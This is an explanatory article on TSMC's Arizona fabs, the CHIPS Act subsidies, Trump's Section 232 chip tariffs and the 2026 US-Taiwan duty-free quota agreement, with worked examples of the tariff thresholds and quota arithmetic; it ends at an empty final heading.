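# TSMC Arizona and the Trump Administration's Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs

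## Why did Trump attack the CHIPS Act, and what did he want in its place?

TSMC Arizona is the US subsidiary of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The name also refers to the company's factory campus in Phoenix. Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987 as a "foundry", a business that makes chips other companies design. It is now the world's largest contract chipmaker, and its American customers include Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom. Since 2025 President Donald Trump has used the Phoenix campus as his main example in arguing that tariffs are a better way to bring chip factories to the United States than the subsidies Congress chose in the CHIPS Act of 2022.

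Both policies stem from worry about how heavily the United States depends on Taiwan for chips. TSMC makes over 90% of the world's leading-edge logic chips, according to NIST's *TSMC Arizona*, a page on the company's federal award. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the Commerce Department agency that runs the subsidies.) Logic chips process information in phones, computers and AI data centres, and the leading-edge ones are made with the newest manufacturing processes. American companies lead the world in chip design, but manufacturing has largely moved abroad. *Information on Projects Funded to Strengthen U.S. Supply Chain* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the US share of global chipmaking capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to 10% in 2022. That year, the country made no leading-edge logic chips at commercial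 scale.

The pandemic showed the risk of relying on overseas chip factories. When they shut down, car assembly lines ran out of parts and the shortage fed inflation, according to PBS. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and a blockade or invasion could cut off far more chips than the pandemic did.

TSMC announced the Phoenix project in 2020, during Trump's first term, and added a second fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers) to the plan in December 2022. The company delayed mass production at the first fab from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers who could install the equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that the first fab was contributing to TSMC's profits by July 2026. TSMC planned to start moving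 equipment into the second fab in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027, and work had begun on the site of a fourth.

### How the CHIPS Act pays

President Joe Biden signed the CHIPS Act in August 2022. It provided $39 billion for factories, $11 billion for research, and a tax credit for companies that build chip plants.

The grants work much like reimbursement. A company applies, signs a non-binding preliminary agreement, passes the Commerce Department's checks and then negotiates a final contract with a list of milestones, such as completing a building, installing equipment or reaching a certain output. Commerce pays part of the grant each time the company proves it has reached a milestone. GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) describes the deadlines. Each milestone has an expected date and a later due date, and the company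 loses money only if it misses the due date. If the company has not finished the whole project by a final "clawback" date, Commerce may demand back what it has already paid.

Commerce can also lend companies money for construction and equipment. Companies claim the tax credit separately, through the tax system, and do not compete for it. Congress first set it at 25% of qualifying capital costs. On a project as expensive as TSMC's, the credit can be worth more than the grant. A quarter of $65 billion is about $16 billion, though not all of the project's costs would qualify.

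Commerce completed TSMC Arizona's award on 15 November 2024, ten days after Trump won the presidential election. According to the Commerce Department's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS Incentives Award with TSMC Arizona*, TSMC would get up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans towards three fabs, on which it planned to spend more than $65 billion. The grants covered about a tenth of the cost. Including the loans, this was the largest package in the program and almost a third of everything Commerce had awarded by July 2025. A senior Biden official denied that the election had affected the timing. But finalizing the award protected it from a later repeal of the law because, as Axios' *Biden administration finalizes $6.6 billion TSMC award* (2024) pointed out, a final award is a binding contract that the government cannot undo without cause.

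It is less clear how much of the $6.6 billion TSMC has received. Wendell Huang, the company's finance chief, said that a first $1.5 billion arrived in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *TSMC "Support for the Semiconductor Act Will Continue"*. TSMC's accounts for 2024 and 2025 show about $4.8 billion in subsidies, but Taiwan News noted that this sum combines money from the United States, Japan, Germany and China. Commerce had paid $13.1 billion to all grant recipients by April 2026, GAO found, and $7.865 billion of that went to Intel. That leaves about $5.2 billion for everyone else, so TSMC had received somewhere between $1.5 billion and $5.2 billion by then.

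### Trump's case for tariffs

Trump set out his alternative on two consecutive days in March 2025. On 3 March he hosted TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, at the White House, where Wei announced that TSMC would invest another $100 billion in Arizona. The money would pay for three more fabs, two plants for advanced packaging (assembling finished chips into usable components) and a research centre. The announcement raised TSMC's planned investment in the state to $165 billion, which the company has since increased again.

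In *Remarks on Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), Trump said that if TSMC made its chips in Taiwan and shipped them to America, it would face a duty of "25 percent or 30 percent or 50 percent or whatever the number may be". If it made them in Arizona, it would owe no tariffs. Trump called this "the incentive we've created or the negative incentive". His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the Biden administration had given TSMC a $6 billion grant, about 10% of the cost, to get $65 billion of investment, whereas the new $100 billion was coming because the company could "avoid paying tariffs".

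Wei explained the investment differently. He thanked Trump for his support, going back to 2020, and then thanked his American customers: "Without their support, we probably cannot make it true." He did not mention tariffs, but this is weak evidence about their role, because a chief executive standing next to a president has reasons to choose his words carefully. Still, the claim that tariffs brought the money came from Trump and Lutnick, not TSMC.

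The next evening Trump took the argument to Congress. "Your CHIPS Act is a horrible, horrible thing," he said, according to the Miller Center's transcript, complaining that companies "take our money, and they don't spend it". He said TSMC was getting no money and had come because "they didn't want to pay the tariffs". He asked the Speaker of the House to get rid of the law and put any remaining funds towards the national debt. In April he was blunter. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that all he had done was tell the company it would "pay a big tax", perhaps as high as 100%, if it did not build.

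Making chips in Arizona costs TSMC more than making them in Taiwan. A grant closes that gap by using taxpayers' money to make Arizona cheaper, while a tariff closes it by making imports from Taiwan more expensive. If a company shipped $10 billion of chips a year to the United States, a 25% duty would cost $2.5 billion a year, and the company would save money by moving production if doing so added less than that to its annual costs. A tariff requires no Treasury spending and may raise some revenue, but importers pay the duty on whatever still comes from abroad, and many of them are American technology companies or their suppliers.

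Some of what Trump told Congress was wrong. He presented the whole $165 billion as an investment for which the government was paying nothing, but $65 billion of it was the project that Biden's Commerce Department had agreed to support with $6.6 billion in grants. Lutnick had acknowledged this the day before. Trump also complained that companies pocket the money without spending it, though the program pays them only after they reach a milestone. He said the government had given out "hundreds of billions of dollars", but the chip subsidies totaled $52.7 billion, and Commerce had paid out only a fraction of that.

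### The tariff power he turned to

The Constitution gives Congress the power to set tariffs, so a president cannot normally set them alone. Congress has delegated part of that power through several laws, including Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. Section 232 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, and it works in stages.

The commerce secretary first opens an investigation, on his own initiative or at the request of another agency or an affected industry, and consults the Pentagon. He then has 270 days to report to the president on whether imports of the product threaten to impair national security, and to recommend what to do. The test is broad because the secretary and the president must weigh both military needs and the effect of foreign competition on the economic health of American industries.

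If the secretary finds a threat, the president has 90 days to decide whether he agrees and, if he does, what action to take and for how long. He may set a quota, negotiate with the exporting countries, or impose a duty, for which the statute sets no maximum rate. He must normally put the measure into effect within 15 days of deciding on it. If he negotiates and gets no agreement within 180 days, he can turn to other measures. He must explain his decision to Congress in writing within 30 days of making it, but no step requires a vote in Congress.

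A chip tariff was easier for Trump to achieve than repeal of the CHIPS Act, which needed a majority in both houses of Congress. The tariff needed only a report from his own commerce secretary. The Commerce Department had not yet opened an investigation into chips on the day of the White House event. It opened one in April 2025, which led first to a threatened tariff of about 100% and then to a much narrower duty, set out in a proclamation in January 2026.

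### What the law's defenders answered

Trump's call for repeal drew applause in a chamber that had passed the law less than three years earlier, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Calls for End to $52 Billion Chips Act Subsidy Program* (2025) noted. But the law had supporters in both parties. Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, were among the lawmakers who pressed for chip subsidies in 2021. When Trump tried to scrap the program, some Republican senators whose states had benefited from the money protested, Fortune reported. Projects in Arizona, New York and Texas accounted for nearly three-quarters of the funding for facilities.

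Democrats had made their case for the CHIPS Act before Trump attacked it. When Commerce completed TSMC's award, Biden said the agreement would "spur $65 billion dollars of private investment", and his administration credited public money with a large part in some $450 billion of chip and electronics investment announced during his term. That total is limited evidence of what the subsidies achieved, because it counts announcements and doesn't show how much companies would have built without help. TSMC had chosen Phoenix two years before the CHIPS Act passed.

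The timing of companies' decisions is a better argument for the grants. In January 2024, while still waiting for its award, TSMC delayed the second Phoenix fab by at least a year, citing uncertainty over the funding as one reason, according to the Congressional Research Service. Chip companies also began recruiting in anticipation of subsidies as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill, according to a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper cited in the same report. These decisions show that the companies did not regard the subsidies as meaningless, but they do not prove that the grants were good value or that a tariff would have achieved less.

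### What the administration did with the law

Congress did not repeal the CHIPS Act, and the administration kept using it. GAO found that between August 2025 and mid-July 2026, the Commerce Department made awards to five more companies for nine new projects, some of them for mining and magnets.

The administration also reopened the contracts it inherited. On 31 March 2025 Trump created an office in the Commerce Department, the US Investment Accelerator, and told it to negotiate better deals than Biden's. In June Lutnick told senators that a federal contribution of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed more appropriate. By April 2026 Commerce had amended its agreements with 14 recipients. Many of the changes were modest, such as dropping requirements to provide childcare for employees.

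The sharpest break with the CHIPS Act's grants came in August 2025, when the government converted Intel's remaining funding into shares, taking 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion came from Intel's CHIPS Act factory award and $3.2 billion from a related defence program. Commerce also removed the milestones Intel had not yet reached and treated its projects as complete, because the company had already spent as much on eligible costs as the award was worth. Trump had complained about companies that take public money without building, yet this deal released Intel from its remaining construction targets, though it gave the public a stake in the company that the original grant had not. Research fared worse than factories, as Commerce cancelled research awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress had set aside.

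TSMC kept its full grant through the renegotiation. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no award that the government had publicly cancelled or cut. TSMC met Lutnick's 4% standard by raising its promised investment from $65 billion to $165 billion, which reduced its $6.6 billion grant from about 10% of the investment to 4%. The Commerce Department's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) puts the total at $265 billion, which makes the grant's share smaller still. Lutnick could fairly call that a better ratio for taxpayers if TSMC builds what it has promised.

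Meanwhile, Trump increased one part of the subsidy by signing a budget law in July 2025 that raised the tax credit from 25% to 35%. If the extra ten points applied to all of TSMC's original $65 billion investment, they would be worth $6.5 billion, about as much as the entire grant. The real gain on those three fabs is smaller because some costs do not qualify and the first fab was already running when the rate rose. But the credit is available for any plant on which construction begins before the end of 2026, which could include part of the expansion that Trump said would need no public money.

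## Which chip tariffs were threatened, and which were imposed?

Between March 2025 and December 2026, Trump threatened tariffs of 25% to 300% on imported chips. The only one he imposed in that time was the phase-one tariff, which took effect on 15 January 2026 and placed a 25% duty on a narrow range of advanced computing chips. It does not apply to most chips for use in the United States, and in practice it works as a charge on certain AI chips that American companies sell to China. The broad tariff he had threatened was still a plan in early December 2026.

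### The investigation and the threats of 2025

The Commerce Department opened its Section 232 investigation into chips on 1 April 2025, according to *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case. The investigation covered chips, the machines that make them, and "derivative products", meaning goods that contain chips. Including derivative products greatly widened its scope, because many chips enter the United States inside phones, computers, cars and servers. A duty on loose chips alone would miss those chips and penalize companies that import chips to assemble products in America.

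The next day Trump announced the reciprocal tariffs. He exempted chips, and on 11 April he exempted smartphones and computers too. Lutnick said that month that separate chip tariffs would follow in a month or two, but they took nine months.

On 6 August 2025, at a White House event with Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, Trump said he would put a tariff of about 100% on imported chips. Companies that were building in the United States, or had committed to build, would pay nothing. If a company promised to build and then did not, the government would collect the duties it had avoided.

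The August exemption was broader than Trump's offer in March, which had spared only the chips that TSMC made in Arizona. It applied to companies rather than to particular chips, so a chipmaker with a plant under construction in Phoenix could apparently keep shipping from Taiwan without paying the tariff. Trump did not say how much a company had to build, whether the exemption would cover everything it imported, or how it would apply to companies without fabs, such as Apple.

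Nine days later, Trump told reporters on Air Force One that the rate might reach 200% or 300%. He said it would start low to give companies time to build, then rise. He expected to set the rate within a couple of weeks but did not, and his August statements had no legal force.

In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration was considering a one-for-one rule. A chip company would have to make as many chips in the United States as its customers imported, and would face a tariff if it fell short over time. A company that promised to make a million chips in a new American plant could import a million duty-free during construction. The rule would have set how much a company had to build, but it would have counted a cheap sensor the same as an AI processor costing tens of thousands of dollars. The administration never adopted it as a general rule, though the duty-free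 quotas it later offered Taiwanese companies also tie imports to American capacity.

Lutnick sent Trump the investigation's report on 22 December 2025, five days before the 270-day deadline. White & Case noted that Commerce had not released the report publicly. The only account of the report's findings is the summary in Trump's proclamation.

### Proclamation 11002

On 14 January 2026, Trump signed the proclamation, which the Federal Register published as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). According to Trump's summary, Lutnick found that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but "fully manufactures" only about 10% of those it needs. Lutnick concluded that imports threatened national security because weapons, power grids, hospitals and telephone networks depend on chips, and a break in foreign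 supply could disrupt them.

The 10% figure works out to only 2.5% of the world's chips (a tenth of a quarter), whereas GAO found that the country had 10% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2022. The word "fully" may explain the gap, since many chips from American fabs go to Asia for packaging, but outsiders cannot check the calculation without the report.

Lutnick recommended acting in two phases, and Trump adopted the plan:

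- **Phase one:** the government negotiates with chip-exporting countries and immediately charges 25% on a "very narrow category" of chips.
- **Phase two:** once the negotiations have concluded, the government imposes broader tariffs at a "significant" rate, together with a tariff offset program that gives lower tariffs to companies investing in US chip production.

Trump committed himself to less than Lutnick recommended. In the operative part of the proclamation, he wrote that he "may consider imposing significant tariffs", depending on how the talks went. He gave no rate or date, and the proclamation does not mention the 100% tariff he threatened in August 2025.

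### Which chips pay the 25%

Importers owe the phase-one tariff on a product only if it enters under one of three customs subheadings for data-processing machines and their parts, contains a chip that falls within certain technical limits, and is not exempt because of its end use. Customs officers normally classify bare integrated circuits under a different heading, so the tariff mainly affects chips already built into modules, boards or servers.

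The technical limits combine two measures. One is memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can move between the chip and its memory each second. The other is "total processing performance", a measure of computing power from US export-control rules:

Total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can theoretically perform each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is the basic arithmetic of a neural network. The formula doubles the count because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies.

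Manufacturers' datasheets already include the doubling, so an importer can multiply the speed on the datasheet by the bit length. If the chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The importer must also use the "dense" speed. Datasheets often list a "sparse" speed, typically twice as high, which assumes the chip can skip many calculations because the numbers are zeros.

The tariff applies to a chip in either of these ranges:

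- performance between 14,000 and 17,500, with bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second (GB/s)
- performance between 20,800 and 21,100, with bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s

Nvidia's datasheet for the H200, an AI chip it launched in 2023, gives a sparse speed of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The dense speed is half that, 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Its memory bandwidth is 4,800 GB/s, so the H200 meets the test. The same calculation with Nvidia's and AMD's published figures for other chips gives these results:

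| Chip | Dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 (SXM version) | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 | No, bandwidth too low |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes |
| AMD MI300X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 5,300 | No, bandwidth too low |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No, both figures too high |

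The tariff doesn't cover the H100, which computes as fast as the H200, because its memory is slower. The B200, a newer and much more powerful chip, is exempt because it is too fast. Taxing the H200 but not the B200 makes no sense as a way to reduce American dependence on the best foreign-made chips. The limits seem written to fit two particular products, and White & Case concluded that Trump meant the tariff for the H200 and the MI325X.

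Even these chips are exempt if the importer declares one of seven uses:

- data centres in the United States
- repairs or replacements carried out in the United States
- research and development in the United States
- startups
- consumer electronics outside data centres, such as gaming, personal computers and cars
- civil industrial uses outside data centres, such as factory robots
- the US public sector

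The commerce secretary can add other uses that he thinks strengthen the American technology supply chain.

The exemptions define a "startup" as any company that qualifies as an "emerging growth company" under securities law, which allows annual revenue of up to about $1.2 billion. A data centre qualifies only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI work. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 100 megawatts would run about 140,000 of them before counting cooling and other equipment. A large company that put H200s in a 40-megawatt data centre would need another exemption, such as the one for research. White & Case still thought the tariff unlikely to apply to chips that stay in the country, but noted that importers had no instructions on how to prove the chips' end use.

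### The link to China

All seven exemptions are for uses in the United States, so a chip that is imported and then re-exported to China qualifies for none of them. In January 2026, the government gave Nvidia and AMD a reason to ship chips to China through the United States.

Trump had said he would allow sales of certain advanced chips to China if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. Alongside the tariff, the Commerce Department issued a rule on when it would license these exports. The seller must show that American customers have enough supply and that the Chinese orders will not take foundry capacity away from them. An independent laboratory must also test the chips in the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States for testing before it can ship them to China. The tariff is due when the chips enter the country, so the government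 collects $250 million on $1 billion of H200s.

An importer that re-exports goods can normally claim back most of the duty, under a procedure called drawback. Trump ruled out drawback for the phase-one tariff, so companies cannot recover the duty this way when they re-export the chips to China. Collecting the 25% as an import duty may have a legal advantage, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

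The phase-one tariff therefore matters very little to TSMC's decision about where to build. It raises the cost of selling some Taiwanese-made chips to China but barely affects sales to the far larger American market. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reported that importers paid almost no phase-one tariff on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the United States in the first half of 2026.

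Hsiao attributed this to the data-centre exemption, but the technical limits probably matter at least as much. To tax the B200 servers behind the current AI boom, Trump would have to change the limits as well as abolish the exemption, because the B200 is outside both ranges.

### Where phase two stands

The proclamation required Lutnick and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, to update Trump on the negotiations by 14 April 2026. It also required Lutnick to report by 1 July on the market for data-centre chips, so that Trump could decide whether to change the tariff. The 180-day limit on negotiations ran out on 13 July. Trump did not announce a broad chip tariff on or soon after any of these dates.

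The data-centre report had still not been published by 27 August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). Stan wrote that companies planning data centres were having to guess whether the exemption would last. However, the proclamation required Lutnick to report only to the president, so he may have done so privately.

On 2 September Lutnick told CNBC that new chip tariffs were coming and that the big chip companies knew about them. He called the policy targeted and careful and said that companies making chips in America would not pay, but he gave no rate, starting date or list of products, according to 황 (2026), in *美 상무장관 "미국서 만들면 관세 없다"⋯반도체 관세 준비*. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* described a broad tariff with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States. The two accounts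 differ on an important point, whether a company must make chips in America or only commit to doing so. Chips from an American fab are not imports and owe no tariff anyway, so an exemption is valuable only if it also covers what the company still ships from abroad.

Trump has since mentioned several rates:

- At a rally in Dallas on 9 September he spoke of 50%, 100% or 200% on Taiwanese chips. 理財周刊's *川普再喊台灣晶片課200%重稅！半導體供應鏈掀「美國製造」遷徙潮 台積電、環球晶領軍赴美* (2026) cautioned investors that this was a campaign speech and that no such tariff was in force.
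- In November he said that imported chips would face up to 200% in two years' time, according to SETN's *台股失守3萬7！川普喊200%關稅點名台灣偷晶片 台積電德州建廠時間曝*.
- On 4 December he helped break ground for TSMC's fifth Phoenix fab and said that the tariff on products made in America was zero, as 이 (2026), in *트럼프, TSMC 애리조나 5공장 기공식 참석…“관세 정책 성과” 강조*, reported. After the ceremony he warned that companies without American factories could face up to 300%, depending on the industry, according to Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*.

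None of these figures is a reliable guide to phase two. They differ by a factor of six, and Trump has put none of them into a legal document. The November remark is similar to his suggestion in August 2025 that the rate would start low and rise, but two years after the November remark would be November 2028, about two months before his term ends.

Trump could still impose phase two quickly. Lutnick's finding already covers all chips, chipmaking equipment and derivative products, so a new proclamation would not require another investigation. The two-phase plan also helps him with the deadlines in Section 232. In 2021 a federal appeals court upheld an increase in steel duties on Turkey that Trump ordered after those deadlines had passed, because the increase continued a plan he had adopted in time. In Proclamation 11002 he likewise described a "plan of action, with adjustments over time".

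### How the chip tariff fits with other US tariffs

The reciprocal tariffs rested on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that this act does not give the president power to impose tariffs. The ruling did not affect Section 232. In a 1976 case about oil, the court had decided that the president's power to restrict imports under Section 232 includes charging fees on them.

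The administration then turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against countries whose trade practices the government finds unreasonable. In July 2026 it imposed duties on 60 economies over goods made with forced labour, including a 10% duty on certain Taiwanese products, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026). TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026) reported that economists in Taiwan expected little effect on the chip industry.

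On 25 November Greer proposed a second set of Section 301 tariffs, on 14 economies that he accused of building too much manufacturing capacity. Taiwan's rate would be up to 15%, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). The public can comment until 5 January 2027, and the duties are not yet in force. Greer's office complained that two Korean companies hold more than 70% of the world market for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, Lee reported. But the proposed tariffs exclude chips, cars, steel and other goods already subject to Section 232, according to 日本時事新聞's *米USTR、日本製品に最大15％の関税案 通商法301条で「過剰生産」と判定* (2026).

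If Greer adopts that proposal unchanged, most imported chips will be exempt from the new duty because Section 232 covers chips, even though the only Section 232 chip tariff in force applies to almost none of them.

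## How does building in Arizona protect TSMC from the tariffs?

Building in Arizona entitles TSMC to import a quota of chips without paying Section 232 duties. The US and Taiwanese sides agreed in January 2026 to give these quotas to Taiwanese companies that build in the United States, with larger quotas for companies that build more capacity. The quota will save TSMC money only if Trump imposes the broad phase-two tariff.

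### What TSMC asked for

The Commerce Department opened its chip investigation in April 2025 and invited public comments in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). TSMC Arizona responded in early May with a letter from its corporate secretary, T.C. Morris Cheng. The company asked the government to consider exempting it from tariffs on foreign-made chips, according to ABC15's *TSMC, Intel seek tariff exemptions as Commerce Department probes chip import effects*. TrendForce's *Giants Split on Chip Tariffs* (2025) reported that TSMC also supported extending the tax credit for chip plants. According to Taiwan News, TSMC wrote that any government action should "do no harm" to US security goals, in which it included its own production in Phoenix.

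TSMC warned that tariffs could damage the Arizona project by raising construction costs, in some cases enough to make planned or half-built American plants unprofitable. TSMC has to import some of the most expensive machines it installs in Phoenix, and a tariff could cover those too. Tariffs could also make electronics more expensive, so people would buy fewer of them and TSMC would earn less. According to EMSNow's *TSMC to White House*, the company wrote that weaker demand "could create uncertainty around the timeline" for the Arizona fabs and leave it less able to pay for them.

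TSMC's letter to Commerce is its most direct statement on the tariffs. In it, the company said new import restrictions "could" create uncertainty for its "significant investment plan in Phoenix", as the Taipei Times (2025) reported. TSMC was thus using its $165 billion plan as a reason not to impose tariffs, while Trump was citing the same plan as proof that the threat of them worked. Because TSMC was lobbying against the tariffs, it had reason to stress the harm they might do. Trump brushed off many such concerns from industry and pointed to TSMC's expansion, according to Fortune (2025).

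### Taiwan's claim that TSMC was exempt

On 6 August 2025, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on chips but promised to spare companies building in America. The next day, Liu Chin-ching, head of the National Development Council, the Taiwanese cabinet's economic planning body, told a briefing in parliament that TSMC "is exempt" because it has American factories, according to Fortune's *TSMC gets a reprieve from Trump’s 100% chip tariffs* (2025). Liu also argued that Taiwanese chipmakers without American plants would keep their lead if their competitors faced the same duty. TSMC's shares rose to a record, as Bloomberg's *TSMC Shares Rise to Record on Optimism Over US Tariff Exemption* (2025) reported.

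Liu was interpreting Trump's remarks from the day before, and Trump had signed nothing. Kao wrote more cautiously in the Taipei Times that companies that had invested or pledged to invest in the United States were "expected to be exempt".

Julien Chaisse, a trade-law professor at City University of Hong Kong, also thought TSMC would probably escape the tariff, but he saw a risk for the rest of Taiwan's chip industry. According to CityU's *Professor Julien Chaisse quoted in The Straits Times* (2025), Washington could extend the tariff to goods with Taiwanese components by changing its rules of origin, which decide what country a product counts as coming from.

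### The January 2026 agreement

Taiwan got a written promise on 15 January 2026, the day the phase-one tariff took effect. The United States and Taiwan have no formal diplomatic relations, so the offices that represent them, the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, signed a memorandum of understanding. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* sets out the rule for chips:

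- While a Taiwanese company is building new US chip capacity, it may import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties. This applies during an "approved construction period", and imports above the quota pay a lower, preferential rate.
- Once the company has completed the project, it may import 1.5 times the new capacity without paying the duties.

Commerce did not say what the preferential rate would be. On 26 November 2026, Cheng Li-chiun, the Taiwanese vice premier who leads the negotiations, said that Taiwan had secured a rate of 15% on imports above the quota, or less if a lower rate was available (謝, 2026, *美國「232調查」 鄭麗君：無人機獲15%不疊加為全球最低*). The 15% would be "unstacked", meaning that it would include the ordinary customs duty instead of being added to it. This makes little difference for chips, because the ordinary US duty on them is already zero.

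If Cheng is right, the 15% ceiling could matter to TSMC as much as the quota does. Under a 100% tariff, TSMC would still owe only 15% on the chips above its quota. But if the ceiling also protects Taiwanese companies that have no American project, it weakens the threat that is supposed to make them build, because building would save them at most 15%, however high a rate Trump announced for everyone else. Commerce promised the preferential rate only to companies that are building, and only during construction, whereas Cheng described it as a general concession to Taiwan. In September, Trump was still talking of charging Taiwanese chips up to 200%, which would break the promise as Cheng describes it.

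Cheng also said that companies investing in the United States would not pay tariffs on related raw materials. That would address part of TSMC's complaint about project costs. Taiwan was still negotiating over polysilicon (the purified silicon used to make wafers), which faces a 15% tariff.

In return, Taiwan promised two sums of $250 billion:

- Taiwanese chip and technology companies will invest at least $250 billion of their own money in American chip, energy and AI production.
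- Taiwan's government will provide credit guarantees to support up to $250 billion of bank lending for further investment. With a guarantee, the government covers a bank's losses if a borrower fails to repay, so Taiwan would pay out only on loans that went bad.

The investment promise is loosely defined. The memorandum sets no deadline, and Cheng said the timing was up to the companies, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan commits to investing US$250 billion in U.S. chip sector* (2026). It was also unclear in January whether the $165 billion TSMC had already pledged would count. In July, TSMC added another $100 billion, which would cover 40% of the target, and the Commerce Department presented the money as a result of the agreement.

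Other companies' plans are much smaller. In September, Taiwan's economics ministry described $20 billion of planned US investment on top of an earlier $35 billion, mostly from chip companies, their suppliers and businesses connected with AI servers, according to the Taipei Times' *Taiwan firms plan new US investment* (2026). The guarantee scheme has also started small, raising $1.375 billion in a first round involving fifteen banks, according to a June headline from Taiwan's Central News Agency, which covered the tariff talks the same day in *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026).

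### A worked example

Suppose a company plans a US fab that can process 100,000 wafers a month, and imports chips equal to 300,000 wafers a month. Suppose also that every wafer is worth the same and that imports above the quota pay 15%. These numbers are illustrative and are not TSMC's. The average duty on the company's imports is:

Average duty = rate × (imports − quota) ÷ imports

During construction the quota is 2.5 × 100,000 = 250,000 wafers. The company imports 300,000, so it pays 15% on the 50,000 above the quota, an average of 2.5% across all its imports. After completion the quota falls to 150,000. If imports and the 15% rate stay the same, the company pays duty on half its wafers, and the average rises to 7.5%.

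Finishing the fab therefore triples the company's duty bill, if its imports stay the same. They may not, because the new fab can now make 100,000 wafers a month that the company used to import. The last row of the table shows what happens if it does:

| Stage | Duty-free quota (wafers a month) | Imports | Imports that pay duty | Average duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During construction | 250,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 | 2.5% |
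| After completion, imports unchanged | 150,000 | 300,000 | 150,000 | 7.5% |
| After completion, US fab replaces 100,000 imported wafers | 150,000 | 200,000 | 50,000 | 3.75% |

In the last row, the company pays duty on 50,000 wafers, as it did during construction. The average is higher only because the company imports fewer wafers in total. The quota falls by exactly the new fab's capacity, so a company that runs the fab at full output and sells all of that output in America can supply as many duty-free wafers as before. It is worse off if the fab is slow to reach full output, as often happens in chipmaking, or if its American sales grow.

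A company can also keep its quota up by continuing to build. In the example, starting a second fab with a planned capacity of 40,000 wafers would add 100,000 to the quota and restore it to 250,000, if Commerce counts finished and planned capacity separately. TSMC is building its Phoenix fabs one after another and broke ground on the fifth in December 2026, so for years it could have some capacity under construction that earns the higher multiple.

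A company that finishes a fab and uses its whole quota supplies 150,000 wafers from abroad for every 100,000 it makes in the United States, so 40% of its supply is American-made. Lutnick told CNBC in January that he wanted 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain in the United States, according to Focus Taiwan. The match may be a coincidence, and the quota covers only what a company sells in America, while Lutnick was talking about Taiwan's whole supply chain. Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that Lutnick's goal would not be met even under the agreement. His ministry expected Taiwan to still be making about 80% of chips at the 5-nanometre level or better in 2036.

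### What the two sides still have to settle

The example measures capacity in wafers, but Commerce has not said publicly what unit it will use. TrendForce, citing Reuters, described the quota as covering "chips and wafers", which leaves the unit unclear. The unit matters because one wafer can hold dozens of large AI processors or thousands of small, cheap chips.

Whether Commerce measures the quota in wafers or in dollars could change the duty a great deal. Suppose that 250,000 of the 300,000 imported wafers are worth $20,000 each and the other 50,000 are worth $5,000 each. If Commerce counted wafers and let the company choose which ones to import under the quota, the company would choose the expensive ones and pay duty only on the cheap ones. Its average duty during construction would then be about 0.7% of the value of its imports instead of 2.5%. A quota measured in dollars would prevent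 this.

Commerce's fact sheet also leaves open whether packaging plants count as chip capacity, how long an approved construction period can last, and whether TSMC's first Phoenix fab, which was running before the agreement, counts as "new". TSMC's quota depends on the answers. In May 2026 Cheng said that Taiwan's government would help companies negotiate their individual quotas and the products they covered, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan seeks reassurances as U.S. weighs potential semiconductor tariffs* (2026). She wanted Washington to confirm the relief before it imposed a chip tariff. In June, 中央社 reported, she said that until Washington confirmed it, the later the tariff came, the better.

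### Whether the promise is in force

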